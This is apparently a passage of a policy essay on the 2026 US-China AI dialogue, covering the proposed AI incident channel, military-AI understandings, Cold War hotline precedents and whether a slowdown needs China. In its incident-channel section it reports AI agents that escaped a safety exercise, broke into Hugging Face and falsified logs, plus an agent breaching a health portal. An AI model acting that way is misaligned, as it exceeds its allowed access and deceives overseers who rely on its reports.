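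Her warning bears on Bessent's aim. The surest way to keep a powerful model from criminals is not to publish its weights, and most leading Chinese developers do publish theirs. MacCarthy and Schonander advised Washington not to press for restrictions on publishing weights, because Beijing would see them as a way to hold back Chinese companies. They added that the United States does not impose such restrictions on its own developers. So the purpose Bessent gave for the talks in May conflicted with a part of Chinese AI policy that Beijing was unlikely to give up.

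Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, by about 10 July, but the first exchange took place in September, when he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi's state visit. American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence and foreign policy. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations, Global Times reported.

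Using the trade consultations for the AI talks saved time because Bessent and He already led their countries' delegations there and could speak for their presidents. But it also ties the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. By 20 November, new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal were threatening the truce between the two countries, analysts said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue might end with them, just when the two governments would have more reason to fear misreading an accident.

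Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh of eight. Both lists include plans to establish a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, hold another exchange in the autumn, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised the exchange "by November", and the Chinese list "in November". The White House also said the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the English version of the Chinese list still calls it AI.

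The Chinese list also says that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This agreement may matter as much as the dialogue, because a treasury secretary and a vice-premier are not the obvious people to settle a question about a drone or a missile warning.

Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI where it was. But Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep its development under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Three days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had said much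 the same about the UN after the 2024 Geneva talks.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

Bessent set out a broader purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected the governments to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. This agenda doesn't require any Chinese company to stop publishing its models, so it is easier for Beijing to accept than what he had described in May, and it is closer to what Cai had asked for.

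Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, in an interview with CNBC, Bessent gave two versions of an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

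The first promise would cover a ship's defences, which may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. The second probably would not, and each military could decide for itself which operations were major. Bessent also did not say what involvement means, so an officer who approves every target a machine recommends, without time to check any of them, would count as involved.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders in wartime could come to rely on AI recommendations. He noted that the Chinese military wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its opponents. The American military is moving in the same direction. In September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Congress has not passed two bills from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, meant to preserve human judgement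 and accountability, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

The Chinese account of the meeting, as Global Times reported it, contains no promise about military decisions, so an American official trying to hold Beijing to the understanding could quote only Bessent's interview.

Trump's tone had changed since September. Frudd reported that after Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump has not said which regulations he has in mind.

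It is unclear whether the second round, promised for November, took place, so it cannot yet be counted as an achievement of the dialogue. 聯合新聞網 reported that the governments had settled on 27 November, after several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary published on the Chinese business site Caixin on 24 November, still described the round as due that month and argued that it should cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government seems to have announced since then whether the meeting happened. Their silence does not prove much, because the Chinese commerce ministry announced the September exchange only afterwards, in a briefing on trade.

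### Why Washington took up the talks

Mythos changed the kind of danger that officials had in mind. While the administration thought of AI risk as a prediction about machines escaping human control, Vance could dismiss it as hand-wringing. A tool that finds ways into banks and power companies is a much more familiar problem, and bank security is part of a treasury secretary's job. Hackers and terrorists also threaten both governments, so Washington could discuss them with Beijing without first deciding whether to trust it.

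The possibility of up to four presidential meetings in 2026 helped revive official talks, because both governments needed things to announce and a dialogue was easier to offer than a tariff cut.

Bessent says the United States can hold talks with China because it leads in AI. When he announced the talks, he called the two countries "AI superpowers" but described the United States as "the undisputed leader", Semafor reported. On this view, the leading country can discuss safety without seeming to plead for restraint, and the country behind has a reason to listen.

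But the lead can't explain the change of policy. America was ahead in 2024, when the Biden administration held talks, and in 2025, when the Trump administration did not. The claim is more useful for defending talks in Washington than for explaining them, because an official who discusses guardrails with Beijing has to show that he is not giving anything away. Some Chinese participants in unofficial talks believe instead that Americans propose guardrails when their lead is small.

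VOA reported that McGuire, the former Biden official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder. He thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

If Bessent means what he says, the dialogue has a weak foundation. An administration that talks because the United States is ahead would have a reason to stop if China caught up, even though two evenly matched countries would need the talks more.

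### How an incident channel would work

The channel is the most concrete thing the governments have agreed on, but they have explained very little about it. The day after the Washington summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notice would contain.

The escaped agents of 2026 help to show what the governments still have to build. Suppose that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise had entered the network of a hospital in Shanghai instead. A working channel would require roughly these steps:

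1. OpenAI notices that its agents have left the exercise. Because they falsified the logs, its first account may be wrong or incomplete.
2. OpenAI tells an American agency what it knows.
3. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China.
4. They notify a Chinese office of which systems the agents entered, whether the agents are still running, and that nobody ordered an attack.
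5. The Chinese office warns the hospital and sends back questions.
6. The Americans correct the first notice when OpenAI has finished investigating.

Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Without such rules, an American official might learn of the break-in from the Chinese. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold, and each would need technical staff, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution.

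| Part of the channel | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report to their own government | No comprehensive federal law | Rules cover public AI services and serious cybersecurity incidents, but less clearly accidents in a laboratory |
| Threshold for telling the other country | Not announced | Not announced |
| Office that sends and receives notices | Not announced; CAISI has technical staff | Not announced; several bodies could claim the job |
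| Route to the president | Bessent leads the dialogue | He Lifeng leads the dialogue |

China is therefore ahead on the duty to report, while the United States is ahead in having an obvious office for the work. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that an American company might also have told its government in time. But a channel between nuclear powers should not depend on a company's willingness to disclose something embarrassing.

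The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

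Chan's threshold is easier to agree on because it would reveal fewer corporate failures. But officials would first use the channel in an emergency, without knowing how their counterparts write notices or how long they take to answer. A lower threshold would give them practice. The governments could also start with test messages and rehearsals, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has suggested joint or parallel exercises based on imaginary incidents.

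Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better than attacks. If an American company's AI agents entered a Chinese hospital's computer network, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and could easily suspect the American government. Xiao had warned in May that one side might mistake a malfunction for an attack, and an early notice would make that mistake less likely.

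It would also let a government whose hackers had been caught falsely blame a runaway agent. The other side would want evidence, perhaps the agent's activity logs, which might reveal how the company tests its models or where its security is weak. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A sensible compromise would be to send a short first notice and provide technical evidence only if the other side doubted it.

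A technical office would be too slow for some incidents. If an AI system interfered with nuclear command and control, Sisson says, the message should reach both leaders quickly. Bessent and He could relay it, but a crisis might not happen during a round of trade talks, and the Chinese military did not answer a crisis call during the 2023 balloon incident.

Other countries get nothing from a channel between only the American and Chinese governments. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. The two governments could hardly have built a channel for that case on their own. But if they agreed on a standard form for notices, Australia could use it too.

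### Confidence-building measures

The dialogue and the channel do not limit what either country may build, and they include no inspections or penalties. War on the Rocks therefore advises judging them as confidence-building measures rather than as arms control.

The best precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The Americans used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to add permanent risk-reduction centres, housed in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. They extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

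This history is encouraging, but it also shows how long such channels take to build. The superpowers needed 24 years to get from a hotline between leaders to permanent offices that exchanged routine notices, and AI incidents look more like the routine matters those offices handled. The 2016 warning showed that a hotline can deliver a message without changing what the other government does.

Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia announced that it would no longer share information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks points out that even a withdrawal like this has some use, because a government that stops doing what others expect gives them early warning. It adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, which is a fair worry about talks whose main result so far is a promise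 to meet again.

The case for trying anyway is that AI mistakes could lead to war. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran, the United States and China came close to war over a false intelligence report that an AI system had produced. It also cites research in which some language models, including DeepSeek's, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. In either case, an officer would need a quick way to ask the other side what was happening. A channel for AI incidents would therefore need to carry questions about suspicious reports as well as news of escaped agents.

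### Whether to talk, and whether to sign

Senator Blumenthal, the Democrat who doubted that China could be trusted, also told Semafor that the two countries were "more competing than cooperating" and that he saw no way to establish a useful channel. The senators did not split along party lines. Andy Kim, another Democrat and a former diplomat, was open to talks if he could see the details, while James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration.

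Blumenthal's fear of theft applies to exchanging test methods, but hardly to a notice that an AI agent has escaped. His doubt about trusting Beijing is harder to answer, because the channel would fail if Beijing didn't report an accident. Even then, Washington would know at least as much as it does now, as long as it didn't take the silence as a sign of safety and relax its own monitoring.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks but opposes formal agreements. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* gives two historical warnings. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, but Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly developed such weapons on a huge scale. R Street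 expects the same asymmetry in AI, because cheating is hard to detect and AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage.

The naval example is better than the biological weapons one. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention, because it saw little military use for them, so it gave up much less by keeping the treaty than R Street implies. Computing power is also roughly equivalent to tonnage, though verification researchers admit that the equivalence is weakening. Still, R Street is right that a government should not accept a limit if it could not detect violations.

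None of this counts against what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far. R Street itself praises the Cold War hotline and recommends crisis channels. It worries that friendly talks will lead to binding limits because summits are expected to produce results, and Trump's remarks about joint guardrails make that somewhat more likely than it was in May. R Street also argues that the Treasury is the wrong body to set technical norms for AI safety. The Chinese ministry's account of the September exchange supports that criticism, since it mentions no engineers or AI testers on either side.

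MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, would prevent the drift by replacing negotiation with "parallel" action, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would tell the other how it tests for and responds to a particular danger, then adopt any of the other's methods it found useful. Neither would make its safety measures conditional on the other's or promise anything in return, so a government that cheated would gain little. MacCarthy and Schonander also want specialists from the relevant agencies to meet often, with officials senior enough to give the meetings weight.

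Their plan answers R Street fairly well, but it may be too modest. In July they thought that Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism, with agreed red lines for cyberattacks, biology and military escalation, was more than anyone could reasonably hope for. Two months later the governments agreed on the channel, though not on any red lines. Parallel action also works only for measures that a country would want whatever its rival did, which include testing a model for biological risks but not delaying a profitable or militarily useful one.

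Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest gain from the talks was to hear how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. American officials could learn, for example, which Chinese ministry is told first about an accident and whether anyone there has the expertise to understand it. McGuire, who expects little good faith from Beijing, agrees that dialogue could help both governments understand the dangers of advanced AI and could serve as a confidence-building measure, which suggests that the dispute is mostly about the agenda.

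### Whether a slowdown needs China

Some people argue that no slowdown in AI development can be safe unless China joins it, which is a stronger claim than anyone makes in the official dialogue. If they are right, giving China a low priority makes a safe slowdown, the most ambitious safety measure, impossible.

Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead and cut their pace to half, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 16 months. In that time the Americans would have made eight months' worth of progress, so they would have gained eight months for safety work. If they stopped completely, they would be overtaken after eight months and would again have gained eight. At any speed, the time gained before China draws level equals the lead:

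time gained = (1 − speed) × (lead ÷ (1 − speed)) = lead

American companies can slow down without China, but only by about as much as they are ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay is well within that lead. But a pause of several years, which some people think is needed to work out how to control superhuman systems, would have to include China and eventually any other country that could build them.

The claim is therefore too strong as people often state it. China's absence is a reason against a long American pause but has little bearing on a short one. The claim can also mislead, because an American company that does not want to wait two months can say it would gladly wait if China did.

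A joint slowdown would raise another problem, which the talks have not addressed. If both countries froze development on the same day, China would stay eight months behind, and Beijing would see the agreement as a way to keep it there. If they agreed on a common ceiling instead, American developers would stop on reaching it and Chinese developers would catch up, which Bessent and Trump have both said they will not allow. The governments would have to find a compromise between these options, and each would want to check what the other was doing.

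Proposals to slow AI development take different forms. Amodei's plan starts with American and allied developers, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they would support a pause only if it included China from the start. The draft treaty on superintelligence would have governments limit training by international agreement. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported. The statement VOA quoted did not make the pause depend on China.

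Neither government has agreed to any of this. After Shenzhen, Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said that America "must stay ahead", according to Frudd. None of the Chinese scholars whose views Concordia AI collected in May proposed slowing development, although Sun wanted agreed red lines. McGuire hopes that safety agreements will one day constrain Chinese AI, and would accept modest constraints on American AI in return. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep such agreements out of the present dialogue, at least until the two sides trust each other more.

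Trump and Xi may meet again in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent has not named a slowdown among the subjects for the AI dialogue.
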